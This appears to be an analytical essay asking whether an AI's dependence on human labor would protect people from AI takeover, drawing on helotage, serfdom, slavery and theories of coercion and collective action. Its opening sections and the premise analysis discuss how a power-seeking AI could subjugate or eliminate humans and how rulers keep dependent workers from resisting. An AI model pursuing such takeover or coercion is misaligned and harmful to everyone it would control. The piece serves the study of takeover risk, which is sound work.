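# Dominant groups that relied on the labor of those they ruled

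## The hope that an AI's need for workers protects people

Many ruling groups have lived on the work of people they held down by force. Helots grew the grain that fed Sparta's citizens. Enslaved people produced the sugar and cotton that planters in the Americas sold, serfs supplied the incomes of Russian nobles, and colonial governments in Africa and Asia conscripted villagers to build roads and railways. During the Second World War, Nazi Germany ran its farms and arms factories with millions of foreign workers, most of whom had no choice. All of these rulers needed the work of the people they ruled to reach their own goals and had no good substitute for it. Most still kept control for a long time, meaning that they could decide what those people did and keep that ability against their resistance.

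This history bears on a current argument about artificial intelligence. Some researchers fear that a future AI system, far more capable than people and pursuing goals its makers never intended, could take power from humanity or kill everyone. One hopeful reply is based on AI's need for chips, power stations and mines, which in turn need people. Such an AI would be a powerful party relying on the labor of a weaker one, roughly as a Spartan landowner did.

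### What an AI would lose by killing everyone

Jeffrey Heninger made the sharpest version of this reply in a 2023 post for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. He was responding to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written a year earlier that losing a conflict with a powerful enough system would look at least as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead" in the same second. Heninger pointed out that both sides can lose a conflict.

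An AI that killed the people who supply its electricity and hardware would destroy the system that keeps it running. People operate the power plants, replace the parts that break and manufacture the replacements. The processors that do the computing last about five to seven years, and new ones come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, with steps scattered across the world and only a few firms at each. Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, an interactive map of the chain, covers 13 countries and more than 60 companies. Much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten. Engineers pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organizations have found it hard to copy.

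Heninger considered the obvious objections. One is that a very capable AI might work out how to do all of this by itself. He granted that it might, but it could not be confident without trying, so an AI that killed everyone first would be risking its future on untested skills. (Robots with hands as good as human ones would help a lot, but they would still have to learn the particular trades, as people do.) The AI could try to practice beforehand, but people would notice it making its own chips or running its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. Another objection is that the AI could enslave or persuade the people with the right skills until it no longer needed them. Heninger conceded that this might work. He replied only that it would require the cooperation of all the relevant people, in many countries, which looks a good deal harder than winning over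 a small group of the AI's own choosing. This is his weakest reply, and the one that historical cases can test most directly.

His argument also assumes an AI with long-term goals, since only such an AI has a reason to care whether it survives. Heninger thought this assumption might well be false. But if it is, there is also much less reason to expect an AI to grab resources and kill people for them. The remaining risk is something like murder-suicide, which happens among humans and which he thought was still worth worrying about.

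In the LessWrong post *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI is short for transformative AI), Heninger gave a reason to think that an AI which knows it still needs people will not kill them all. One reader objected that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would surely have secured its independence first. That seems right, and Heninger gave no reason to think that an AI would spare people once it had stopped needing them.

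Others have had similar hopes. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a breakdown of the arguments on both sides of the public debate about AI risk, records a speaker who expects superintelligent AI to arrive before AI that can sustain itself. On that view, an AI that brought civilization down would die out with it, and some humans would survive. Economists have made the stronger claim that people whom AI needs will also keep a say in how things go. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) collects several versions of this claim and argues against them. One comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, who wrote in 2022 that where AI complements human workers, people "retain bargaining power in labor markets and in political decision-making".

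### How long the need would last

This protection lasts only as long as AI needs human workers, so it matters when that need ends. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed that it ends when there is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots behind them, that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. Under this definition, AI must already be doing the necessary work, not just be capable of it. If people were still running the power plants when they died, the grid might fail before AI could build and deploy the robots it needed, even if it was capable of running the plants. Cotra expects the gap between ability and use to last a couple of years at most, because AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate themselves.

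In January 2026 Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thought that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robotics and self-driving cars, thinks this is much too soon, and the two debated the question later that year in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Lee's median estimate is fifty years. He puts the chance of such a population within twenty years at under 10 percent, and the chance that it never exists at 10 or 20 percent.

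Lee's main reason is that machines spread slowly through the physical world even when they work. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere, but they still aren't. A robot that could replace a human worker is much harder to build, since it needs a sensitive hand and has to run for years without constant repair. Once a prototype works, Lee would allow another ten to twenty years to build the hundred million or more robots that might be needed. He also shares Heninger's worry about unwritten knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

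Cotra bases her forecast on expecting companies to automate physical and software work at the same time, while AI gets much better at learning unfamiliar tasks. Chipmakers are already struggling to meet demand from AI companies, so companies could profit from teaching machines what the Taiwanese technicians know. If nobody has taught an AI system a job, she expects it to do the job badly at first and then improve by trial and error. The two disagree partly about robot hands and partly about how far intelligence can make up for missing experience, and neither claims to have settled the question.

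Cotra and Lee disagree less about the present. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems rely on the work of tens of millions of people, and Lee did not dispute it. Cotra would like someone to map the whole production chain and track that number as it falls, since an AI that needs a million people poses a different problem from one that needs a thousand.

The need will probably fade by degrees. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separated three stages by asking what would happen to an industry's output if all the people in it stopped work. In farming today the loss would be total, however good the tractors. An industry reaches what she calls adequacy when the machines can produce something, however little, without people. It reaches parity when losing the machines would slow it more than losing the people, and supremacy when output would actually rise if the people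 left. For the industries that make and power AI, adequacy is close to self-sufficiency. Past that point an AI might still lose a lot if people stopped working, but it could survive the loss, and the workers' leverage would shrink accordingly. (Leverage is the ability to change what someone does by withholding, or threatening to withhold, what they need.)

### Extermination and subjugation

Heninger's argument concerns extermination. Under subjugation, people would live on, but an AI would decide what they do and they would have no way to take that power back. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist on distinguishing such outcomes. They write that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the future and still survive and even prosper materially, so showing that people will avoid one outcome does not show that they will avoid the other.

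Loss of control and extinction could also arrive years apart. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the researcher David Dalrymple, who put human extinction ten to twenty years away but thought an irrecoverable loss of control might be only one to five years away. If he is roughly right, people could go on living and working for many years after they lose control.

An AI's need for workers may well protect people from extermination but not from subjugation. Rulers who need workers have a reason to keep them alive, and also to keep them obedient. Cotra herself thinks it plausible that AI systems could hold power while relying on people for key physical tasks. In Mohseni's model, people can end up worse off than they were before AI even while the AI depends on them completely.

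The need for workers also gives incomplete protection against extermination. An AI that needs tens of millions of workers has a reason to keep them alive, along with whoever feeds them and raises their successors, but the world has more than eight billion people. Another LessWrong reader of Heninger's post expected that a greedy AI's quickest and least resource-intensive route to self-sufficiency would involve keeping a number of humans around, possibly for generations, which most people would not consider safe.

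### The hope as an argument

For need to protect people against subjugation too, several further things have to be true. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. For some time, an AI seeking power would depend on human workers.
2. Those workers could withdraw their labor together.
3. They would know that there was something to resist, and would accept the cost of resisting.
4. Withdrawal would hurt the AI before it broke the workers.

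So the AI could not take or hold control during that time.

The first premise is about technology. Cotra and Lee both accept that AI needs people now, but they disagree about how long that will last. The other three premises are about what workers can and will do.

The second premise faces a coordination problem, in which people would gain by acting together but each is at risk if the others do not act. Even if every technician at every power station would be better off if all of them stopped work, a technician who stops alone loses a salary, or something worse, and the stations keep running. The third premise adds a problem of knowledge. It may not be enough for each worker to suspect that something is wrong. They may need common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on, because a worker who can't tell what the others think will probably turn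 up for the next shift. Even a well-informed workforce might decide that it is better off obeying.

The fourth premise concerns whether the AI or its workers could hold out longer in a strike, which depends on which workers stop. If the workers who make chips walked out, an AI with a large stock of new processors could run on them for years. A strike at the power stations would affect it much sooner. In either case, the strikers would need food within the week.

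If any premise is false, the conclusion does not follow, though an AI might still fail to take control for some other reason.

A great many people have been in the situation that premises 2 to 4 describe, in which a more powerful group relies on their work and they appear able to refuse to do it. Where such a group depended on its workers but still controlled them for generations, at least one of those three premises must have been false. Historians can often say which one, and how the rulers made it false. Where the rulers lost control, historians can show whether workers' refusal to work had much to do with it. These cases are the best evidence there is on how people behave in that position, but they can't settle the question alone. They can't show how long an AI will need people, and an AI would differ from a slaveholder in ways that could make the workers' position better or worse.

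### The systems of coerced labor

Coerced labor is work that people do under threat of violence or legal penalty. Its forms differed in how easily workers could organize and in what their rulers lost when workers died.

In chattel slavery, the law treats a person as movable property that an owner can buy, sell, mortgage or bequeath. In the Americas, the children of enslaved women inherited their mothers' status.

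Under serfdom, the law tied peasants to an estate or its lord, and they owed the lord labor or dues. Serfs usually had a household and a plot of land to feed themselves. But in the eighteenth century, Russian nobles also sold serfs without the land, which brought the system close to slavery.

Under Sparta's system of helotage, helots farmed the citizens' land and handed over part of the harvest, while living in their own families and communities. Historians disagree about whether helots belonged to individual Spartans or to the state.

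Under colonial forced labor, a colonial government made its subjects work for the state, private companies or settlers. Some governments drafted workers. Others imposed crop quotas, or taxes that people could pay only by taking wage work, and the people under these rules were often legally free.

Wartime forced labor is work that a state at war extracts from prisoners of war, camp inmates and the civilians of countries it has occupied. A government that expects to win soon, and can seize more workers when it runs short, may have much less reason to keep its workers healthy than a slave owner who paid for his.

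## Why being needed does not by itself give power

In most of these systems the workers heavily outnumbered their rulers. Around 1550 the French student Étienne de La Boétie asked in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* why whole cities and nations put up with a tyrant who has no power except what they give him. The tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so the eyes that spy on people and the arms that beat them must belong to other subjects. La Boétie thought people would be freed at once if they resolved "to serve no more," without even having to attack the tyrant.

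The same thing surprised the philosopher David Hume two centuries later. He wrote in *Of the First Principles of Government* that the governed always have more force than their governors, so rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". He qualified this by adding that a Roman emperor could force unarmed subjects to obey but had to win over his own guards. La Boétie had noticed this too. In his account, five or six people close to the tyrant share in the plunder, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand more run the provinces and the finances, so a great many people have a reason to want the tyranny to continue.

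Both writers also saw why people outside that chain might hate the ruler and still obey. La Boétie remarked that lovers of liberty achieve nothing, however many there are, because they "are not known to one another". Hume pointed out that a tyrant has only one man's strength, so people who fear him must be thinking of what everyone else will do. This explanation seems better than La Boétie's main one, that people born into subjection get used to it. It also reveals a problem with his remedy, which is to resolve to serve no more. That might free a whole people if they did it together, but a person who did it alone would be arrested.

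G. W. F. Hegel's story of the lord and the bondsman, in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), is the most famous account of a master's dependence. Two people each want the other to recognize them as free. They fight, and the one who gives in for fear of death becomes the other's bondsman. The lord has won less than he hoped, because the recognition comes from someone he doesn't respect and everything he enjoys reaches him through another man's work. The bondsman comes to see his own mind in the things he shapes, which gives him a sense of independence that the lord lacks. Hegel is describing how the two men understand themselves, though readers sometimes take the story as a prediction that dependence will bring masters down. The bondsman is still a bondsman when the passage ends, and Hegel doesn't explain how he could use the lord's dependence to make the lord do anything.

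### Emerson's formula

The sociologist Richard Emerson, in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), did offer an explanation. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something that A controls, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. Emerson then equated the two:

- A's power over B = B's dependence on A
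- B's power over A = A's dependence on B

Let A be a planter and B the people who cut his cane. The planter badly wants the sugar and can't get it without them, so his dependence on them is large. By the second equation, their power over him is also large.

Emerson also thought that lopsided relations tend to correct themselves, and he listed four ways this can happen. B can come to want less of what A controls, or can find it somewhere else. A can come to want more of what B provides, usually because B flatters A or gives him status. Or A can lose his alternatives when the people he might have turned to form a coalition. For coerced workers, the second way requires an outside option, such as escape, another employer or free land. The fourth means combining against the planter, and Emerson's own example was Marx's call to the workers of the world. He distinguished all four from what he called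 cost reduction, in which the weaker side changes its values so that obeying hurts less, though the balance of power may stay the same.

Emerson allows A and B to be either persons or groups, and his formula can give very different answers for the two. Suppose a planter has 200 equally productive field hands. If they all stop work, he loses the crop. If one stops, he loses half of one percent of it, and he can probably buy or hire someone else. He depends almost completely on the group but hardly at all on any one member. Each worker depends on him for food, and for not being whipped or sold. The planter therefore has an enormous advantage over each individual worker, even though all of them together could ruin him.

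Emerson recognized that replaceability matters. He asked whether people value a physicist above a plumber because physics is more important or because physicists are harder to find, and thought scarcity had been decisive. He also said that a coalition has to act as one in dealing with the other side. The 200 field hands have the power the formula gives them only if they can act together in this way.

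A second difficulty, which Emerson didn't pursue, is that an armed ruler can create dependence. Workers may already need food and shelter from him, but once he threatens to kill them they also need his permission to stay alive, and nobody else can give it. Emerson's definition is broad enough to count this as dependence. The workers can rarely threaten him in the same way, so a relation in which each side needs the other can still be very unequal.

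### Consent and organization

Gene Sharp, an American theorist of nonviolent resistance, argued in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* that rulers have no power of their own. To rule, they must direct other people's behavior, draw on labor and materials, run a bureaucracy and punish the disobedient, and they can do none of this unless the population and its institutions cooperate. If enough people together withdraw their cooperation, the ruler's power should drain away. Sharp's remedy is close to La Boétie's, but he pays more attention to where a ruler's power comes from.

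Activists have used Sharp's ideas a great deal, but scholars have been slower to examine them. Brian Martin, a sympathetic critic, examined them in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*. He noted that Sharp divides society into rulers and subjects and traces the rulers' power to the subjects' consent. He compared this view with theories that start from social structure.

In *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), the sociologist Michael Mann argued that the masses do not revolt because they are "organizationally outflanked". They have no organization of their own that could carry out a revolt, and they live inside organizations that other people control. His argument works as a reply to Sharp, though he didn't intend it as one.

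William Domhoff argues in *The Four Networks Theory of Power* that classes can fight each other only if both have the means to organize over a large area. Ruling classes usually had those means. For some 2,500 years of Western history, economic life was extremely local, while political and military networks reached much further. Peasants in one valley might never deal with those in the next, though the same army could march into both. Domhoff reports that Michael Mann found class conflict important only in certain periods, including ancient Greece, early Rome and the capitalist era. On Mann's account, ordinary people in prehistory had more power because they could leave, and they often stopped would-be rulers by resisting them or moving to another group.

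Sharp and Mann can both be right, since Sharp describes what would happen if everyone stopped cooperating and Mann explains why they seldom do. But "consent" is a poor word for the obedience of someone who expects to be killed for refusing. Rulers also need some people's cooperation more than others' to stay in control. Field hands who stop work can ruin a planter's crop, but he may keep control of them as long as the militia turns up, and he can recruit the militia from other groups.

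### Why people who want to act may not

Mann's answer fits peasants scattered over a province better than it fits 200 people on one estate, who know each other and can talk. The economist Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), gave a reason why even people in such a group might fail to organize. If all the members will enjoy whatever the group wins, each would rather leave the effort to the others.

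Suppose that a successful strike would be worth 100 to each of 1,000 workers, and that each loses 10 by joining. If all of them join and win, each is 90 better off. But one extra striker might raise the chance of success by only one in a thousand, which is worth 0.1 to that worker. A worker who stays at work avoids the loss of 10 and still gets the 100 if the strike succeeds. Olson concluded that large groups rarely act on a common interest unless something rewards or punishes their members individually. Under coerced labor, the ruler controls most of those rewards and punishments.

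Olson's workers would stay out even if everyone else joined, but many real people would gladly join a strike that was already large and are mainly afraid of being among the first. Mark Granovetter, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), modeled this by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Because it is dangerous to be one of only a few strikers, he expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds than tenured ones.

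His main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, one person still breaks the window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people to act. The riot ends with one rioter, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

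Granovetter found similar jumps in less artificial crowds. When thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, about six people or fewer riot until the spread of thresholds reaches a critical point, and then nearly 100 do. He warned against inferring what people want from what a crowd does. A quiet workforce may be content, or one more willing person may be enough to set off a strike. A ruler doesn't need to frighten everyone. In the first crowd, he could prevent the riot by removing the one person who would have started it, if he knew who that was.

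Granovetter's model assumes that people have complete information. The economist Timur Kuran dropped this assumption in *Now Out of Never* (1991), an article on the East European revolutions of 1989. He argued that people under a repressive government hide what they want, so nobody can tell how many others would join a protest. A country may then be close to revolt while everyone in it, including the police, believes that it is stable.

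Common knowledge can change the result. In the second crowd, one person has acted and 99 are watching. Two of them, Anna and Ben, have a threshold of 2, so each would join if one more person did. Learning Ben's threshold doesn't help Anna, because Ben is waiting for someone else to move and has no reason to expect that it will be her. If Ben also learns hers and Anna doesn't know that he has, she will still expect him to wait. But if they talk and agree to step forward at the same moment, each knows what the other will do, and knows that the other knows it. Once they step forward, three people are acting, so the person with threshold 3 joins. Then the person with threshold 4 joins, and soon all 100 have joined, though nobody's threshold has changed.

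That conversation is also the dangerous part, because Ben may be an informer. Common knowledge can also help a ruler. Spectators at a public execution can see that everyone else is watching, and they may go home more certain that nobody will resist.

### Who can wait longer

Suppose the workers solve all of these problems, and everyone on an estate stops work on the same morning, knowing that the others have too. The ruler cannot farm the land himself, but he has twenty weeks of stores, while the strikers have two weeks of food.

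The ruler has twenty weeks of food in the barn, so he would have to give in or go hungry if the strike could last into a twenty-first week. But the strikers run out of food after two weeks. If they return to work then because they are hungry, he still has eighteen weeks of food left. He depends on these people completely, yet their strike has done him little harm. He may not even need to use force, though he could shorten the strike by seizing their food on the first day.

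To outlast the ruler by waiting, the strikers would need more than ten times as much food, or help from outside the estate. They might do better to strike at another time. If he is down to his last week of stores just before the harvest, two weeks of food are enough. Two weeks are also enough if the crop will rot unless someone brings it in within ten days, because the ruler's stores can't save the crop. Some kinds of work produce nothing that can be stored, which is one reason a few workers at a chokepoint, where they can stop much of the whole operation, may have more leverage than a far larger number of farmhands.

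The example leaves out how much each side is willing to suffer. Strikers who would rather die than return could ruin a ruler who had nobody else to work the land, and he would be wise to settle early. But he would have to believe them, and they would have to keep their resolve while their children went hungry. I expect few strikes would get that far. If both sides can work out who will run short first, the strike may never begin, and the estate will look peaceful.

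### What turns dependence into leverage

A ruler's dependence on a group of workers gives them leverage under four conditions:

1. **Joint action.** Enough of them stop work together for the ruler to feel the loss. (A craftsman with a very rare skill may be able to do this alone.)
2. **Knowledge.** They know that they have something to gain by refusing, and each has good reason to expect the others to refuse too.
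3. **Endurance.** They can hold out until the loss becomes serious for the ruler, despite hunger and whatever violence he uses.
4. **No substitute.** In that time the ruler cannot replace them with other workers or with machines, or buy what they produce from somewhere else.

These conditions affect one another. A full barn gives a ruler time to look for replacements, and a ruler who sets two groups of workers against each other makes it harder for them to trust each other and act together. He may also try to control the fourth condition when labor is scarce, because he has a stronger reason to stop workers from leaving if he can't replace them.

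## When a need for labor leads to more coercion

An employer who is short of workers usually has to offer them more. If he can use force, he can stop them from leaving instead. The economist Evsey Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, argued that landowners want slaves or serfs because labor is scarce.

Suppose anyone can farm good land for free, and a family can grow 10 sacks of grain a year on it. No family will work on an estate for less than 10 sacks. If the estate's land is no better, that is the family's whole harvest, and the landowner gets nothing. But if the family can survive on 4 sacks and can't leave, he can take up to 6. Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work can exist together, but not all three. The American North had free land and free farmers, so few landlords there lived on rent, while the South had free land and planters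 who used slaves.

Domar took the idea from a historian's account of how Russian peasants lost the right to move. Landowners who need workers will try to lure them from rivals, which drives wages up, so they need a government that forbids peasants to leave. Without such a government, peasants who have access to free land will become free farmers. Domar therefore admitted that his theory couldn't predict whether a fall in population would help or hurt peasants, because they would benefit only if they did not become less free.

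He was more confident that when a country's population grows and its technology doesn't change, wages fall until a free worker costs hardly more than a slave. Owning people is then no longer worth the trouble, and the slaves become "free provided they stay poor".

### The same plague, opposite results

The Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population in the mid-fourteenth century and left far more land for each survivor. By Domar's reasoning, this gave landlords a strong motive to tighten serfdom, but in most of western Europe serfdom declined. The historian M. M. Postan, and later the economists Douglass North and Robert Thomas, thought the scarcity of labor had helped serfs because they could leave for empty farms or town workshops. In much of eastern Europe, serfdom survived and grew harsher, in what historians call the second serfdom. Many landlords in Bohemia, now part of the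 Czech Republic, began demanding more labor from about 1500.

Domar conceded that England did not fit his theory, and suggested a political reason. Landlords who had lost most of their peasants would have welcomed free movement, at least for a while, because they hoped to attract peasants from other estates. Those who had lost few would have opposed it. This division would have kept landlords from putting much pressure on the government to bring serfdom back.

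In 1976, the historian Robert Brenner went further and argued that labor scarcity couldn't explain either the decline of serfdom or its intensification. As Klein and Ogilvie (2017) summarize his argument in *Was Domar Right?*, labor became scarce across the whole continent, yet serfdom weakened in some societies and intensified in others. Brenner thought the outcome depended on whether lords or peasants had more power in the struggle between them.

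This is a good argument against the claim that scarcity always leads to bondage. It is weaker against Domar, who expected bondage only where the state sided with landowners. In *Was Domar Right?* (2021), a later version of the Bohemian study, Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards pointed out that countries differed in whether their states did this, so comparing countries can't show whether scarcity also mattered.

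### A model of force and wages

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model in which scarcity can push either way. It has one employer and one worker, who act in this order:

1. The employer decides how much force to prepare, *g*. This could mean guards, or a court that he controls. He also offers the worker a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails.
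2. The worker accepts or refuses. One who refuses gets the outside option, *ū*, minus the harm that the employer can do first, which leaves *ū* − *g*.
3. A worker who accepts chooses an effort level, *a*, which is the probability that the work succeeds. If it does, the employer sells the product at price *P*.

The employer offers terms just good enough for the worker to accept, so the worker ends up with *ū* − *g*. The threat lowers what the worker gets even if the employer never has to carry it out.

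Force is worth more to an employer whose workers try harder. One more unit of force lets him cut the wage he pays for success by one unit. This saves him an average of 0.5 units if a worker succeeds half the time, and 0.9 units if the worker tries harder and succeeds nine times in ten. He adds force until a little more would cost as much as it saves.

A higher price for what workers produce makes success more valuable, so the employer wants more effort and uses more force to get it cheaply. He uses less force when workers have better options elsewhere, because getting hard work out of them then costs him more. He settles for less effort, and force saves him less. Workers therefore benefit both from the better options themselves and from the reduced force.

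In the model, a coerced worker is worse off with a more productive employer, because the employer has more to gain from using force. This suggests that being needed can expose people to more coercion rather than protect them.

Now suppose that the number of workers, *L*, falls. Employers produce less, so the price of their goods rises, which encourages force. But wages in free work elsewhere, *ũ*, rise too, and this discourages it. Let *Q* be the average output of each coerced worker, and let each success produce one unit of goods. A small fall in the number of workers then increases coercion if

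*Q* × *P*′(*QL*) < *ũ*′(*L*)

Here *P*′ is the change in price when total output rises by one unit, and *ũ*′ is the change in the free wage when there is one more worker. Both are negative, so the condition holds when losing a worker raises the price by more than it raises the free wage.

Suppose 100 serfs each produce half a unit of grain, and the price rises by 0.4 for every unit by which the harvest shrinks. When one serf dies, the harvest shrinks by half a unit and the price rises by 0.2, so the left side of the condition is −0.2. If there are few towns and the free wage rises by only 0.05, the right side is −0.05, so the condition holds and landlords use more force. If towns are competing for workers and the free wage rises by 0.3, the right side is −0.3, so the condition fails and landlords use less force.

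Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this may be why the two halves of Europe diverged. Western serfs could leave for the towns, but eastern towns were few and weak, and western demand kept the price of eastern grain high.

The model also shows how landlords can make each other's serfs easier to hold. A runaway may end up under another landlord who uses force. Each unit of force that landlords typically use reduces the value of running away by one unit if half of all runaways end up this way, and by nine units if nine in ten do.

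Brenner's balance of power matters here too, because the cost of force depends largely on law and institutions, such as whether slavery is legal, and a strong landlord class can presumably lower that cost. The model takes the cost as given, so it can't explain why some lords had the state's support. It also assumes that each worker decides alone and can't join a strike or revolt, so it describes what happens to workers who are needed but can't act together.

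### Two tests, and a plague in Estonia

Klein and Ogilvie studied the effects of labor scarcity under a single set of laws in 11,349 Bohemian villages, using a tax register from 1757. The register listed each village's amount of land, number of households, and the days of labor they owed their landlord. The average village had 13 or 14 households, which together owed about 27 days of human labor a week. Many also had to bring their draft animals.

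Klein and Ogilvie compared villages with different amounts of land per household, allowing for village size, nearby towns and differences between estates. Landlords demanded more forced labor where workers were scarcer. In about three-quarters of villages, 10 percent more land per household went with roughly 2 to 3.4 percent more days of forced labor. When they counted the work of animals as well, the increase was 5 to 10 percent in nearly all villages. The effect faded where labor was extremely scarce, probably because serfs needed most of their time to feed themselves. Towns made almost no difference, and all but Prague and one other had fewer than 5,000 people.

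Harsh landlords might have driven serfs away, which would also leave more land per household. Klein and Ogilvie reply that custom fixed the size of farms and that householders could rarely leave, which seems fair for most villages. A more serious limitation is that a labor shortage in one village hardly changes what its serfs could earn elsewhere. The comparison therefore reflects the landlord's motive for coercion but mostly leaves out the better opportunities elsewhere that a countrywide shortage might give serfs.

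A plague comes closer to a shortage of that kind. Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, studied three plagues that struck Estonia between 1605 and 1712, the last of which cut the population from about 400,000 to 170,000. Deaths varied greatly from place to place, and the variation was unrelated to earlier local conditions. Using thousands of records of what serfs owed, Raster found that labor scarcity substantially increased coercion, especially where serfs lacked alternatives to working for their lord. Few serfs had a good alternative, because the German-speaking landowners controlled access to the towns and helped each other recover runaways.

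Dippel, Greif and Trefler's *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* (2015) examines the opposite change, in which employers came to need workers less. It covers 14 British sugar colonies in the Caribbean from 1838, when slavery ended there, to 1913. At first the freed people seemed to have gained a lot of leverage. In many colonies at least half of them left the plantations within months, and wages rose sharply. But by 1848 wages had fallen to pre-emancipation levels, because the planters had learned to use the law. They evicted workers who left mid-season and destroyed their crops. Governments kept public land off the market and jailed people for farming abandoned estates, and some paid to bring in indentured workers from India.

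Over the whole period the price of sugar fell by three-quarters. Wages showed no correlation with sugar prices, although the fall should have lowered them. To find out why, Dippel and colleagues gathered wages, exports and imprisonment rates from the annual reports that each colony sent to London. They used sugar's share of exports to measure the planters' strength. They estimate that the falling price cut wages by 24 percent where sugar remained dominant. Where sugar disappeared, wages rose by 20 percent and imprisonment fell by more than half.

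In the Virgin Islands, hurricanes wrecked the plantations and many planters abandoned their land, so former slaves could raise livestock on their own plots. In Barbados, planters kept growing sugar on all the land they could. Within about twenty years, wages in the Virgin Islands had risen roughly 2.7-fold relative to those in Barbados.

Weak coercion might have caused sugar's decline rather than resulted from it, so Dippel and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the part of the decline that hurricanes and unsuitable land could explain. They got nearly the same result. Their measure of coercion is rough, since it counts prisoners jailed for any reason. Sugar's share of exports also reflects both how much planters wanted cheap labor and how much political power they had, so the study can't separate Domar's explanation from Brenner's. Under either explanation, these workers did best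 where the planters, who had most needed their labor, gave up and left.

### Which work can be forced

Some kinds of work are much easier to force than others. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued in 1984 that pain can make people work hard but is a poor way to make them work carefully. An overseer can see who has fallen behind in a cane field, and whipping that person will probably speed them up. Fear is much less useful when a job calls for attention and judgment, so an owner who wants such work done well has reason to offer rewards.

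Bohemian landlords behaved much as Fenoaltea would predict. Klein and colleagues report that the landlords used forced labor for unskilled tasks that were easy to watch, and paid workers, many of them local serfs, for tasks that needed care or skill. But Klein and colleagues attribute this to the cost of supervision, so their findings support the pattern Fenoaltea describes more than his psychological explanation for it.

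Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer another explanation for the pattern. When coerced workers learn a skill useful only to their present employer, they become more valuable to that employer, who then uses more force against them. They therefore have a reason to avoid learning such skills, and even to damage the employer's equipment. They also have a reason to learn anything that would help them earn a living elsewhere.

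Domar noted that many slaves in the United States were trained in crafts. Their bondage is one objection to Fenoaltea, but it is compatible with the claim that careful work draws rewards, because an owner can reward and coerce the same person. He might pay a blacksmith for good work and still send men with dogs after him if he ran. Skill could get a slave better treatment, but it also gave the owner more to lose if the slave escaped.

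## Terror in Sparta's rule over the helots

Few ruling groups have depended on their workers as completely as the citizens of Sparta did. Helots farmed land in Laconia, the region around Sparta, and in Messenia, the richer country west of the Taygetus mountains. The citizens lived in Sparta and spent nearly all their time on politics, training and war. Each man had to supply his dining group, or mess, with barley flour, wine, cheese and figs every month or lose his citizenship. Stephen Hodkinson, in *Spartiates, helots and the direction of the agrarian economy*, puts the average household's land at about 20 hectares, which no citizen could have farmed himself while keeping up with his duties in town. Spartans without full political rights were called hypomeiones, or "inferiors", and most of them had fallen behind with their mess dues, according to *Spartans and Perioikoi* (2011).

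Tyrtaeus, a Spartan poet of the seventh century BC, compared the conquered Messenians to donkeys loaded with goods for their masters, and said they owed half the harvest. Hodkinson thinks that helots went on paying a share of the crop until the third century BC. Taking a share gave a master some reason to care how the helots farmed, and it meant that a helot household with many workers could keep a surplus.

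### How many helots there were

No ancient writer left a reliable count of the helots, so Walter Scheidel, in *Helot Numbers*, estimated how many the land could have fed in the early fifth century BC, when there were about 30,000 Spartans, including women and children. He assumed that farmers left half the land fallow each year. He subtracted a sixth of the barley harvest for seed, a tenth of the rest for spoilage, and then what the Spartans used. He then calculated how many helots the remainder could feed, assuming that barley supplied 70 percent of their calories.

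| | Lowest case | Highest case |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 115,000 hectares | 145,000 hectares |
| Barley per sown hectare | 650 kg | 900 kg |
| Total harvest | 37.4 million kg | 65.3 million kg |
| After seed and spoilage | 28.0 million kg | 48.9 million kg |
| Used by Spartans | 11.3 million kg | 6.7 million kg |
| Left for helots | 16.7 million kg | 42.2 million kg |
| Barley per helot per year | 241 kg | 193 kg |
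| Number of helots | about 69,000 | about 219,000 |

The range is wide because the uncertainties multiply. Assuming more land and better yields raises the usable harvest by 75 percent. If the Spartans also use less of it, the amount left for helots is two and a half times as large. If each helot eats a fifth less, the same grain feeds a quarter more people, so the highest total is more than three times the lowest. Scheidel regards all these figures as probable maximums, since the Spartans must have traded some grain and some of the land may have gone unused.

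Herodotus wrote that seven helots went with each of the 5,000 Spartan soldiers to the battle of Plataea in 479 BC, which makes 35,000 helots. Scheidel's model allows for between 17,700 and 55,800 able-bodied helot men, with an average of about 30,000. Herodotus could therefore be right only if harvests were good and everyone ate little, and even then most of the able-bodied men would have had to leave their fields. The historian Peter Hunt thinks Herodotus based the number seven on the depth of the Spartan battle line. Another historian, Thomas Figueira, relies more on the ancient texts than Scheidel does, but he too treats seven to one as an upper limit, according to *Helots and Their Masters in Laconia and Messenia* (2005), a review of the book that contains both studies.

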